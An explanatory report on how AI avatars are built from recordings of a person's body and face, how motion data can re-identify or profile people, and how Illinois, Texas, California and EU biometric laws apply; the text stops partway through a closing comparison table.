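# Privacy, Consent and Ownership in AI Avatars Made from a Person's Captured Body and Appearance

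## How a recording of a person becomes an avatar

An avatar is a digital figure that represents a person and can be animated. Players of online games have picked avatars from menus for decades, but a newer kind is made from a recording of a real person. A camera or headset records how the person looks and moves, software reduces the recording to numbers, and a generative model (one that produces new images, video or 3D figures after training on many examples) turns those numbers into a figure that resembles the person. Companies supply such avatars for presentations, virtual meetings and games. The avatars raise questions of privacy, because the numbers describe someone's body, of consent, because the figure can do things the person never did, and of ownership, because the person, the company and sometimes a third party each contribute to the result. The answers depend a good deal on what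 the software extracts and who keeps it.

Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Capabilities and requirements of generative artificial intelligence in metaverse applications and services*, a specification for a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union, repeat a standard definition in which an avatar represents "the user inside the virtual environments". This definition assumes that the person the avatar shows also controls it. That is often true, but a company can hand an employee's avatar to a colleague or let a program speak through it. In this report, the depicted person is the one whose body or appearance the avatar reproduces, and the operator is the person or program controlling it at a given moment. The platform is the company that runs the avatar generator or the virtual world. Other users are the people who meet the avatar there, and bystanders are people the camera recorded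 by accident.

*How to Build Digital Humans?*, a survey by Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026), defines an avatar as a function, I = A(C), which takes a control signal C and returns an image I of the person. The control signal contains a pose or facial expression, a camera viewpoint and sometimes lighting. It cannot change who the figure looks like, because the system sets the figure's identity earlier, when it creates the avatar from photographs, video or a text description. Under this definition, the control signal does not have to come from the person depicted.

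The survey also separates three stages by who runs them and how often. The system's builder trains a general model of human bodies and faces once, at considerable expense. An end user then runs the creation stage once for each avatar. Animation runs for every frame shown on screen.

### From video frames to body numbers

A dance teacher who wants an avatar for virtual classes might film herself with a phone for a minute. At 30 frames a second, the phone stores 1,800 images. Software finds her in each image, draws a box around her, and marks her shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and other joints as keypoints. At this stage, each keypoint has two coordinates in the image and no depth. *MoViC* (2026), a system for steering a humanoid robot by video, starts with a detector that returns such boxes and keypoints. Other models then reconstruct the body in three dimensions about ten times a second.

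Newer models can skip the separate step of finding the joints. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Meta that estimates pose, body shape, skeleton and camera position directly from one image. A user or another program can supply keypoints as optional hints when the image is ambiguous.

Either way, the result is a parametric body model, a 3D human figure whose form depends on a short list of numbers. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the figure line up with the person in the picture. *SMPL* (Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) describes the body model that Yang and colleagues still call the most widely used. It is a mesh of 6,890 points with 23 joints, controlled by two lists of numbers.

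The pose list, θ, has 72 entries. Three entries for each of the 23 joints give its rotation relative to the joint before it in the skeleton, and the other three give the direction the whole body faces.

The shape list, written β, commonly has 10 entries by convention, though Loper and colleagues now distribute a version with 300. They took about 2,000 body scans of each sex, adjusted them all to the same pose, and ran principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of examples differs most. Each entry measures how far a person's body is from the average along one of those directions. No single entry corresponds to height or waist size.

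The two lists combine as follows:

M(β, θ) = W(T + Bs(β) + Bp(θ), J(β), θ)

T is the average body at rest. Bs(β) shifts its surface towards this person's build. Bp(θ) adds corrections for posture, such as the change in an elbow when it bends. J(β) places the joints according to build, since a taller person's knees sit higher. W then rotates the surface around those joints into the final position. *Deep Inertial Poser* (2018) describes the shape term as modelling the subject's identity.

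The dance teacher's one-minute video produces 129,600 pose numbers (60 seconds × 30 frames per second × 72 numbers per frame), plus one set of 10 shape numbers. Her position in the room takes another three numbers per frame, which are not included in the 72. At four bytes a number, the pose data take up about half a megabyte, so a platform could delete the video and still keep the dance using very little storage. A single high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 has sixteen times as many pixels as the whole minute has pose numbers.

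Pose is the position of a person's joints at one moment, and it changes from frame to frame. Motion data is a sequence of poses over time. Body shape is a person's proportions and build, which stay nearly constant during a recording and for a good while afterward. Appearance is the person's face, skin, hair and clothing, which SMPL leaves out. The face and skin hardly change within a session, while clothing may be different the next day. Facial expression changes as fast as pose, and avatar systems handle it as part of the control signal.

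Newer capture methods record far more than 72 numbers. *CADENCE* (2026) predicts 341 per frame, including 180 for the fingers and others for the jaw and facial expression. Part of the increase adds no detail, because *CADENCE* uses six numbers for each rotation where SMPL uses three. Ten of the 341 describe body shape, and *CADENCE* predicts them again for every frame.

A person has one build, but software that estimates it from separate frames will return slightly different builds. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026), a study of forces in human joints, deals with this by refitting the body model with one list of shape values for the whole video.

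The disagreement between camera angles is harder to remove. For *CalTennis*, Demler, Xie and colleagues (2026) filmed 40 tennis players with two to six synchronised phones and ran five leading models on each view separately, so any difference between views had to be error. Body pose agreed to within about 11 centimetres per joint, but estimates of where the player stood differed by 0.9 to 3.6 metres on average. Height, limb length and proportions also shifted with the camera angle, and each model seemed to have its own bias. The evidence on body shape is mostly qualitative and gives no error rate, but it suggests that a shape list from one phone video is only a rough measurement of a body. Demler and colleagues consider the joint angles already good enough for careful use in recognising people by their gait.

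### Adding appearance, from one photograph

SMPL on its own produces a bare mannequin. To make it look like the teacher, many current systems attach small, soft, coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussians, to the surface of the body model, so that the blobs move with it. If many cameras have recorded the person from all sides, software can adjust the blobs until the rendered figure matches the footage. One phone against a wall does not capture enough views for that, so the system needs what Zielonka and colleagues call a prior, a model of how people in general look and move, trained on recordings of many other people.

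*SVAD* (Choi, 2025) starts from a single photograph. A video diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a clip appears, animates the person in the photograph. The movement comes from a 189-frame sequence in a research dataset, in which a different person turns full circle with arms outstretched. The software rescales ten regions of that subject's body to match the person in the photograph. The clip tends to lose facial detail, so *SVAD* builds a separate 3D head from the photograph and blends it into the front and side frames, but not the back frames, where the head model deteriorates. Another model then sharpens details such as hands and clothing texture.

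Choi then trains the avatar on the synthetic frames as if they were real footage. The process takes five to six hours per person and produces an avatar that can take new poses in real time.

The avatar's back is therefore based on synthetic images rather than photographs of the person. In Choi's own tests on four subjects, ExAvatar, an earlier method, averaged 29.8 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy when given about 200 real video frames. Choi's method averaged 22.4 from one image, which corresponds to roughly five times the squared error. ExAvatar averaged 21.9 when it was also given only one image. By this measure, the synthetic frames brought the avatar only slightly closer to the actual person. They mainly made it look more believable from the side and the back.

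A frontal photograph doesn't show the person's back, as *MoGA* (2025) points out, and methods that generate the missing view have trouble keeping it consistent in three dimensions. *AHOY! Animatable Humans under Occlusion from YouTube Videos* (2026) warns of "plausible but incorrect details" in body regions that never appear in the footage. If the teacher has a tattoo on her shoulder blade and films only her front, the avatar will probably lack it and may have something else in its place.

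SMPL represents only a minimally clothed body, so when software fits it to a dressed person, the shape numbers are also a guess about the body under the clothes, which the camera did not record. Other users see one continuous figure with a real person's face and cannot tell which parts of it came from the camera.

Avatars have become faster to make, and anyone who has a photograph of a person can now, in principle, start making one. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Human Representation with Human Gaussian Model* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no training on each new person. It takes 9.7 seconds of computing per input frame from a single camera, including 8.8 seconds to generate the views the camera did not capture. *FiCA* (2026) takes 5 seconds to turn one portrait into an avatar that an operator can drive in real time. *GenLCA* (2026) generates animatable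 full-body avatars from an image or a text description, after training on ordinary videos that show people only in part.

### Copying gestures from a short video

HeyGen, a company that sells avatar videos, built its 2026 model to capture how a person talks, which a photograph can't show. Its technical report, *Avatar V* (2026), describes a generator that takes a reference video lasting from a few seconds to several minutes, an audio track and a text description of the scene, and returns video of the person speaking the words in the audio. If the customer has a script but no audio track, a companion system clones the voice from as little as 10 seconds of sound.

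The model needs no separate training for each person. Software converts the reference video into tokens, which are small blocks of numbers, and every layer of the generator can use all of them while producing new frames. The tokens carry fixed traits, such as the shape of the teeth and the texture of the skin, and habits, such as the rhythm of speech, the way a smile forms, and how the hands move during a sentence. Longer references give the model more of these habits to copy. HeyGen trained the model on pairs of clips that show the same person in visibly different settings, so that it had to learn what stays the same about the person and could not simply copy the room. HeyGen also trained it to predict a second stream of data, which represents facial and head movement over time, along with the picture.

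HeyGen measured the likeness with face templates, which are compact numerical descriptions of a person that software can compare with others. Generated frames scored 0.840 for similarity to the reference image, and real footage of the same people scored 0.861, so a face-comparison program would rate the two almost equally. Human viewers did somewhat better at telling them apart. Three annotators, shown 18 pairs of real and generated clips, picked the real one in 77.8% of their judgements. HeyGen ran these tests itself on small samples, and the subjects came from talking videos publicly available online.

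The model produces new gestures in the person's manner, for sentences the person may never have spoken, rather than replaying gestures from the reference video. These gestures are a second kind of guess, beyond those in the single-photograph case.

### Live control, and what different devices record

Once the dance teacher has an avatar, she can drive it live. A camera films her, software estimates her pose in each frame, and the avatar takes that pose on the students' screens. SAM 3D Body needs several seconds to estimate the pose in one image. *Fast SAM 3D Body* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to about 65 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, or about fifteen frames a second from one ordinary camera. Drawing the figure is faster, and the avatars of Liu and colleagues render at over 120 frames a second.

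The live signal does not have to come from the recorded teacher. A substitute can stand in front of the camera, or a program can send stored poses, and the students will see the same figure. With Avatar V, nobody has to move, because sound controls the picture.

The device determines how much of the body the platform receives. An external camera can capture the whole body and the room behind it. A phone selfie captures the face in detail and usually little below the shoulders. A virtual-reality headset often tracks only the head and the two hands. The position and orientation of these three points take 18 numbers per frame, a quarter as many as in SMPL's pose list. Software must infer the elbows, hips and legs or leave them out. These numbers are still motion data, although they include no picture of the person.

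Headsets with inward cameras also capture the face. In *Generative Head-Mounted Camera Captures for Photorealistic Avatars*, Bai, Seo and colleagues (2025) note that these cameras record only part of it, and in infrared, which makes it hard to match their images to a photorealistic avatar. They train a generator to supply the matching images. EgoAvatar, a 2024 research prototype from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Google, uses a single downward-facing camera on the head to drive a photorealistic full-body avatar. But each user must first visit a motion-capture studio, where the team records how that person moves and how their clothes respond.

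Products already in use fall at both ends of this range. Meta's Horizon mobile app has a feature called AutoGen that uses a selfie to suggest avatars "inspired by your appearance", which the user can then edit. The software estimates points on the eyes, nose, mouth and facial contours, along with skin tone and the size, shape and colour of some features. Meta says it does not use this information to identify anyone. HeyGen's product, Avatar V, is designed to produce a convincing copy of a person, and the company reports that it has served millions of generation requests. HeyGen requires verification from the depicted person before it creates a custom avatar.

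### What the process leaves behind

At the end of the teacher's session up to four different things exist, and different parties may hold them.

| What remains | What it contains | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Photographs, video and sound, including the room and anyone in it | The depicted person, the platform |
| Template or body parameters | Face template, shape numbers, motion data | The platform, and in a live session the devices of other users |
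| Generator weights | The learned numbers inside the model, from training on many people | The company that built the generator, or anyone at all if it is open |
| Finished avatar | The figure itself, ready to animate | The platform, the depicted person, an operator with access |

Deleting the data used to make an avatar does not necessarily delete the avatar. For AutoGen users in the United States outside Illinois and Texas, Meta begins deleting the selfie, the facial points and the predicted attributes as soon as the user picks a final avatar, and allows up to 14 days to finish. It keeps the avatar until the user deletes it or closes the account. Separate notices cover hand tracking, eye tracking and facial expressions, which would include most of the live signal that drives the avatar.

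Systems also differ in whether the avatar is separate from the model's weights. Choi's method trains a model for one person, and the trained weights are the avatar, so deleting them deletes it. *AHOY!* tunes a video generator to one person as a step towards the avatar, which leaves a second set of personal weights that must be deleted separately. HeyGen uses the same generator for all customers. Only the encoded reference video is specific to one person, and the company processes it once and can reuse it for any number of new scripts. There may therefore be no avatar file to hand over, only the stored reference and the videos made from it.

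In a shared virtual world, the platform either sends other users' devices finished images of an avatar, or sends the avatar once and then a stream of poses, which the devices use to draw it. The second method puts the dance teacher's motion data on every student's device.

Bystanders and the people in the training data may never have opened the app. A detector that looks for people will find the teacher's flatmate walking past the door as readily as it finds the teacher, and the flatmate stays in the recording even if the avatar leaves them out. For training data, Yang and colleagues used licensed stock photographs and studio captures, among other sources, and released their model openly. HeyGen started from 50 million raw videos. A generator uses what it learned from the people in such recordings to fill in a stranger's back. Those people have no avatar, and probably no account, through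 which to ask for deletion.

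## Whether body shape and movement identify a person

Motion data from an avatar can identify the person behind it without a name, a photograph or a voice, if someone has another recording of them to compare it with. How well this works depends on what "identify" means, and most published accuracy figures are based on a fairly narrow definition.

### Identifying, verifying, linking and inferring

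Suppose the dance teacher's platform keeps motion data from 200 teachers. In identification, software compares an unlabelled recording with data from all 200 and picks the most likely match. In verification, someone logs in as the teacher, and the software compares that person's movement only with her stored data. Linking connects two recordings, for example by concluding that the teacher's work account and an anonymous gaming account belong to the same person. Linking counts as re-identification when it connects nameless data to a particular person or account. Trait inference estimates traits such as age, sex or health, and doesn't require an earlier recording of the person.

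Most identification experiments use a classifier, a program that sorts each recording into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier trained on 200 teachers has only those 200 possible answers, so it will name a teacher even if a student is wearing the headset. Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, note that a login system needs an extra "intruder" answer for people who are not on the list.

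Rack, Kobs and colleagues (2023) describe a way round this in *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*. They trained a network to turn about 33 seconds of head and hand movement into a template of 192 numbers, so that templates from the same person lie closer together than templates from different people. Adding a new person means storing a few of their templates, which takes seconds. In principle, the software can also label a recording as unknown if its template lies far from all the stored ones. The researchers trained and tuned the network on 36 players of the game Half-Life: Alyx and tested it on 27 others, who each played on two different days. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the network could use all the data from both sessions. But the software had stored templates for all 27 players, so the test did not measure how often it would label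 a stranger as unknown.

### What a new face and username leave in place

A user who swaps a lifelike avatar for a cartoon robot changes only the appearance. The headset still sends the same head and hand data. The headset's height above the floor reveals roughly how tall the user is, and the furthest points the hands reach reveal arm length. The new avatar also reproduces the rhythm and path of each gesture, because it would be useless for conversation or dancing if it didn't.

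A platform could rescale every user to the same height. Baldoni and colleagues tested a similar approach on recordings of 60 people playing four games, with 30 people per game. They divided out each player's average height, which left arm length and movement style in the data. Identification accuracy fell by at most three percentage points in the two slow games and by two to eleven points in the two fast ones. Their best program for a forklift simulator still identified the player correctly 99% of the time.

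People can, to some extent, recognise someone they know from movement alone. In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski taped reflective markers to six people and filmed them, then turned up the contrast until only moving points of light remained. Viewers who knew the six recognised their friends 38% of the time, when guessing would have given about 17%.

### The study of 55,541 players

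Until 2023, the largest identification study of virtual-reality users had 511 participants, and it was unclear whether movement could identify one person in a large group. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks with two sabers in time with music. Some players install BeatLeader, an add-on that uploads their scores to a public leaderboard along with a motion recording of each play. Its administrators supplied about 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 users in more than 40 countries.

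For each sliced block, the software summarised the position and rotation of the player's head and hands in the second before contact and the second after, using five statistics such as the maximum and the average. It then added 22 numbers describing the block and the cut, for a total of 232. The researchers trained their classifier on 150 such samples per player, or five minutes of movement. They tested it on separate sessions, almost always from a different day, so that it could not identify players just by where they had stood in the room.

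The classifier identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, 92.78% from one minute, 73.20% from ten seconds, and 48.45% from a single two-second sample. A random guess among 55,541 people would be right about 0.0018% of the time, so even the two-second result is about 27,000 times better than chance.

The study also helps separate the role of body shape from that of movement. The eight most useful of the 232 numbers were proxies for height and arm length, and together carried about 12 bits of information. That is enough to tell roughly 4,000 people apart, but singling out one person among 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits. Body measurements accounted for 22.9% of what the classifier learned and movement for 73.9%. This suggests that body proportions greatly narrow the list of candidates, but that identifying one person in a large crowd also requires movement data.

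Practice made players easier to recognise. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time for the 5,000 or so players with at least 100 recordings, and did much worse on those with five or fewer, even though it trained on the same amount of data from each player. Nair and colleagues think experienced players settle into a repeatable style. A dance teacher who demonstrates the same steps every week may likewise be easier to recognise than her students.

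### Fixed lists and false matches

The classifier chose from a list that included all 55,541 players, so every wrong answer named somebody else. At 94.33% accuracy, it misidentifies about 3,150 of them. A platform can't use this figure to predict what would happen with a recording of someone who had never uploaded a score.

Accuracy on a closed list differs from a false-match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that a matcher wrongly accepts. The difference matters because researchers often compare motion data to fingerprints. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023), which proposes a motion anonymiser, describes motion data as identifying users at a rate of over 1 in 50,000, comparable to a fingerprint scan.

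Suppose a matcher has a false-match rate of 0.1%. In verification it makes one comparison, so an impostor gets through one time in a thousand. If a platform uses the same matcher to search 50,000 people, it should expect 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 false matches. If the right person is on the list and the matcher finds them, the platform gets about 51 names, one of them correct. Otherwise, all the names are wrong. The false-match rate would have to be below 0.002% for the platform to expect fewer than one false match.

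Measured error rates for movement have been well above 0.1%. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by R. Miller, N. K. Banerjee and S. Banerjee (2021) that matched people across three headset models. Its equal error rate, the rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was between 1.38% and 7.78%. At that setting, a search of 50,000 people would return about 690 to 3,900 false matches. A stricter setting would return fewer false matches but miss the right person more often.

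Rack and colleagues suggest using movement templates to keep banned users from coming back under new accounts. With 1,000 people on the ban list and a false-match rate of 0.1%, each innocent newcomer would match one banned person on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 63% of these newcomers would match at least one.

A search that narrows 50,000 people to 51 is still useful to anyone who also knows the person's country or usual playing hours. In the Beat Saber study, the classifier's top three candidates included the right player 97.25% of the time.

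Studies are also hard to compare because accuracy depends on how many people the system has to choose among. In the assembly task that Wang (2026) analyses in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, accuracy was 98% with 24 people, 95% with 48 and 93% with 100. Most of the earlier experiments that Wang tabulates had fewer than 50 participants, so a score above 90% in one of them is little evidence of how accurately people could be identified on a platform with millions of users.

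### Gaps in time, poor data and other games

*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a university course held in virtual reality, where 183 students met in small groups for up to eight weekly sessions. The students talked and built things together, which is closer to an ordinary meeting between avatars than playing Beat Saber is. When the training and test data came from the same sessions, the software identified all 183 students from about five minutes of test movement per session. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, accuracy was 49% with about five minutes of movement and 78% with two sessions of roughly 25 minutes each.

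To isolate the effect of delay, Miller and colleagues also trained the software on data from one week and tested it on data from another. They measured how often it ranked the right person above a randomly chosen other student. Their fitted estimate fell from 86% after one week to 74% after seven, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

There is less evidence on longer gaps. Frizzo and colleagues report that performance fell from 86% to 71% over time in a field study by Liebers and colleagues (2023), and that the reference data would therefore need refreshing about every nine months. An attacker whose only recording of someone is a few years old would probably do even worse, though the rate of decline over years is not known.

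Poor data gives less protection than one might expect. Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, took the 500 Beat Saber players with the most recordings and degraded their motion data in several ways:

- They cut the frame rate from 30 frames a second to one.
- They added random noise with a standard deviation of up to five metres.
- They rounded every value, in the coarsest case to the nearest whole metre.
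- They discarded everything except a single number describing the rotation of the left hand.

Accuracy on individual 30-second clips fell in the harsher conditions. When the software combined its predictions across many clips, it still identified all 500 players at one frame a second, with rounding to the metre, and from the single left-hand number. It also identified all of them with two metres of noise, and over 90% with five metres.

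Each of these heavy users had 400 recordings for training, so the result applies to an attacker with a great deal of data. Nair and colleagues also tested each kind of damage separately and used only one game. Still, a platform that lowers the frame rate to protect its users would ruin the experience well before it hid the identity of anyone who plays regularly.

Changing the activity reduces identification accuracy much more. In Baldoni and colleagues' study, each participant played two games, one fast and one slow. Within a single game, the best programs identified about 80% of players or more, and over 95% in Beat Saber and the forklift simulator. When the researchers trained the programs on one game and tested them on the other, none reached 30%. That is well above the 3.3% expected from guessing among 30 people, but it isn't much use for identifying anyone. The within-game scores are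 also somewhat inflated because the training and test data came from the same ten-minute session.

The 30% ceiling seems to reflect the method as much as how identifiable people are from their movement. Baldoni and colleagues used fairly simple programs with little training data. Frizzo and colleagues report that Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) reached 78.5% across five games with a template-based approach. Linking a person's gaming account to their work meetings therefore looks feasible, though at an accuracy well below the headline Beat Saber result.

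Rack and colleagues applied a network trained on Half-Life: Alyx to 41 new people throwing a ball, recorded on three headset models. It beat a classifier trained on the ball-throwers by 12 percentage points when both used data from all the headsets. This shows that a trained network can transfer to a new activity, but not that a person's ball-throwing can be matched to their play in another game, because both the stored and the new recordings were of throwing.

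Equipment may account for part of the signal. Different models of headset and controller track movement slightly differently, and most Beat Saber players presumably used the same device throughout. The classifier did not receive the device's name, but it could have learned how each device tracks movement as well as how each player moves. Someone who buys a new headset might therefore be harder to recognise than the study suggests.

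Hardly any of this work tests people who are trying to avoid recognition. Participants in *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) knew the researchers were recording their movement, but did not know which features would identify them.

### Who can obtain the movements

Research on the subject has grown quickly since the Beat Saber study. *SoK*, a September 2026 review by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, covers 134 papers on motion privacy in virtual and augmented reality, 100 of which appeared after August 2022. It sorts attackers by how they get the data.

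Device attackers control the headset, its operating system or the platform. They receive the most precise data, before any protective software can alter it, but they are usually known companies that could suffer if they were caught misusing it. Real-time attackers watch a live session. They may be app developers who receive motion data through the headset's programming interface, or other users who record the avatars around them. Their data is often patchy, and the person they record may never find out. Post-hoc attackers work from stored recordings, such as research datasets, application logs and leaderboards. They need no contact with the person, but they only get what the recording preserved.

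The dance teacher's students could be real-time attackers in two ways. If their devices draw her avatar from a stream of poses, they already have her motion data. If the platform sends only finished images, a student can record the screen and run keypoint software on the avatar. *MoSign* (2026), a proposal for authenticating anonymous users, calls this the "analog hole" of virtual reality. Encrypting the motion stream does not close the hole, because other people need to see the avatar move in order to use it.

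The accuracy of this second route is less certain. The Beat Saber results come from headset measurements, whereas a screen recording may be short, badly angled or partly blocked. The degradation experiment gives some reason to think that moderate errors would do little to protect the teacher, since rounding every position to ten centimetres made almost no difference. Current pose software's estimates of each joint's position differ by about that much between camera angles. But these errors change with the camera angle, so they could cause mismatches that rounding and random noise do not.

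An eavesdropper on the network may be able to identify a person without seeing their movements. Baldoni and colleagues measured only the size and number of packets passing between a headset and the computer rendering the game. From these, their best programs identified between 82% and 84% of the 30 players in each game. They suspect that the traffic depends on what the game shows, which depends on how the person plays.

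To identify someone by name from their movements, an attacker also needs a reference recording of that person. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) recorded 27 survey interviews between people represented by avatars, including questions about income and relationship conflicts. They withheld the audio, replaced names in the transcripts, prohibited re-identification and give researchers access only on request. The dataset still includes gaze, face, body and hand movements. Someone with access and another motion recording of a participant could try to match that recording to the dataset, and a correct match would reveal the participant's answers.

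### What cameras and gait add

Nearly all of the evidence above concerns a head and two hands. Of the 62 papers in the review that tested attacks, 40 used head movement, 28 used hand movement, 28 used eye movement, three used full-body motion and one used the face. Many papers used more than one of these. An avatar made from a phone video contains full-body motion, so the largest set of headset studies covers only part of the data that the dance teacher's platform holds.

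Camera-based gait recognition helps to fill this gap. Researchers were using gait, the way a person walks, to recognise people and estimate their age and sex long before headsets became common. Gait recognition uses the movement of the hips and legs, which most headsets do not track. It also works on people who have never owned a headset or opened an account, such as the flatmate who walks past the door while the teacher is filming. Unlike a headset user, the flatmate may not know that a device is capturing their movement.

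Ibragimov and colleagues note that gait researchers have had trouble collecting data because cameras are often far away, outdoor conditions vary, and recruiting participants is slow. Headsets avoid most of these problems because the sensors sit on the body, and players have uploaded hundreds of thousands of recordings. Gait studies have shown that people can be identified from whole-body movement filmed from outside, while headset studies have tested identification among tens of thousands of people. The 94.33% accuracy from Beat Saber does not measure how well a street camera, or a program matching a dance video to street-camera footage, would identify someone.

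Making an avatar from an ordinary phone video produces joint angles for the whole body. Demler and colleagues, who filmed the tennis players, already consider such angles usable for gait recognition. The list of body shape values from such a video is rougher and probably a weak identifier on its own, although it could still rule out many candidates.

### Inferring age, sex and health

An attacker who cannot name a person may still learn something about them. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their bodies, backgrounds, habits and health. They sorted 50 of the answers into two categories each, such as older or younger, and trained a separate model to predict each one from head and hand movement. For each player, they averaged the predictions from up to 100 recordings. The test groups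 were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy per person |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Weight | 85.0% |
| Country | 81.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Marital status | 73.3% |
| Ethnicity | 70.0% |
| Income | 68.8% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Any mental disability | 63.0% |
| Any physical disability | 62.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |
| Has had COVID | 55.0% (no clear difference from guessing) |

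The models beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for 41 of the 50 attributes. Only two or three would be expected to pass by luck, so the overall finding is hard to dismiss. The individual scores call for more caution because each rests on 60 to 140 test predictions, the answers were self-reported, and over 80% of the respondents were male. For measurements such as height, the researchers also usually left out people in the middle of the range, which made prediction easier than it would be with the general public.

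The models may also have inferred some attributes indirectly. Age shows in how someone swings a saber, and older players are more likely to have married, so a model could guess marital status even though it probably doesn't affect movement. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the privacy problem is the same either way. That seems right for advertising, where a correct guess is useful however it was made. The argument is weaker as support for a claim that movement reveals a medical condition.

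The models also predicted a player's controller type with 85.0% accuracy and headset with 76.7%. This supports the suspicion that equipment affects motion data. Some of the other predictions may partly depend on this effect, for instance if richer players buy different headsets.

Health is the most sensitive case and one of the least studied. Of the 62 attack papers in the 2026 review, 49 dealt with recognising people and eight with health or physiology. The disability scores above are also much weaker evidence about an individual than they may sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 players have a physical disability, and a model is right 62% of the time both for players who have one and for those who don't. It would correctly flag 62 of the 100 and wrongly flag 342 of the other 900, so about 85% of the players it flagged would have no disability.

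## When the law treats body and avatar data as biometric

A platform can hold data that identifies a person and still fall outside biometric data laws, because each law defines biometric data differently. Some laws use a closed list of traits that includes fingerprints but not gait. Others cover any data that could identify someone, regardless of what the company does with it. A third group covers data only if the company processes it to identify people. Some laws combine these tests, and much of the dispute over avatars concerns data that meets one test but not another.

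### The wording in Illinois, Texas, California and the EU

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) allows anyone aggrieved by a violation to sue, which helps explain why so many of the cases below rely on it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, the only biometric identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the eye's retina or iris, and scans of "hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height and weight. Biometric information is anything "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company converts or stores it, except information derived from the items excluded above.

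These exclusions make avatars built from photographs hard to classify. The photograph is not an identifier, and information derived from it is not biometric information, but a measurement of the face in the photograph may be a scan of face geometry, which is an identifier. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court let users sue over face templates that Facebook had made from uploaded photographs.

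The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* has almost the same list, with "record of hand or face geometry" in place of a scan. It applies to capture for a commercial purpose, and the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Since January 1, 2026, it has exempted the "training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" involved in developing or offering AI systems. The exemption does not apply if someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

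California covers many more traits. Its Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information as physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, alone or with other data, to establish a person's identity. This definition appears in *SB 1223*, enacted in 2024, and in *CA SB435*, a bill held in committee in August 2026. A copy of the statute published by Proteus Cyber, a software vendor, includes "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information among the examples. Another clause treats biometric information as sensitive when a business processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a consumer".

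*Rethinking privacy for avatars*, by Sorrentino and López-Guzmán, quotes an earlier California definition of biometric data, which covered characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity. Under that version, a platform storing a recording of someone's walk had to consider what anyone could do with it. The current version depends on what the platform does or plans to do with the recording. However, some of its listed examples still depend on possible use, such as face images from which software could extract a template. It isn't obvious how a court would reconcile those examples with the rest of the definition.

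The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) also define a separate term, "physical or biological identification or profiling". It covers automated measurement of the body, including gestures, to identify someone or infer their emotions. It excludes characteristics that do not identify a particular consumer and could not reasonably be linked with one. Software that guesses a named dancer's mood from her posture could therefore count as profiling even if the posture data is not biometric information.

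Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Whether data meets this definition depends mostly on whether it can identify someone. Article 9(1) prohibits processing "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions such as explicit consent.

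Under the GDPR, data counts as biometric only if it has undergone specific technical processing. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide to the GDPR, gives the example of extracting facial features from a picture to measure them. Recital 51, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its UK version, treats photographs as biometric data only when processed by specific technical means that allow unique identification.

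Lawyers disagree on whether the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) includes the purpose of the processing. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* argues that data is biometric only if the processing aims at unique identification. On a more literal reading, data can be biometric under Article 4(14) and still fall outside the prohibition in Article 9. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers the nature of the data, the means of processing and the purpose before it places data under Article 9. For a platform that only animates avatars, both readings lead to the same result on the prohibition.

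### Five items from one recording session

Suppose the dance teacher's platform keeps her joint skeleton from one frame, her ten body-shape numbers, a 3D scan of her face, motion data from a recording of her walk, and a finished cartoon avatar. It uses all five only to draw and animate her. The likely answers on whether each is biometric are below. Most rest on the wording of the laws alone, because courts have dealt mainly with faces and voices.

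| Item | Illinois | Texas | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint skeleton | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Body-shape numbers | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Face scan | Yes, if it can identify her | Yes, unless the AI exemption covers it | Probably not | Yes on a literal reading of Article 4(14), but outside Article 9 |
| Recorded walk | No | No | Probably not, although the examples include gait | Probably yes on the same reading, but outside Article 9 |
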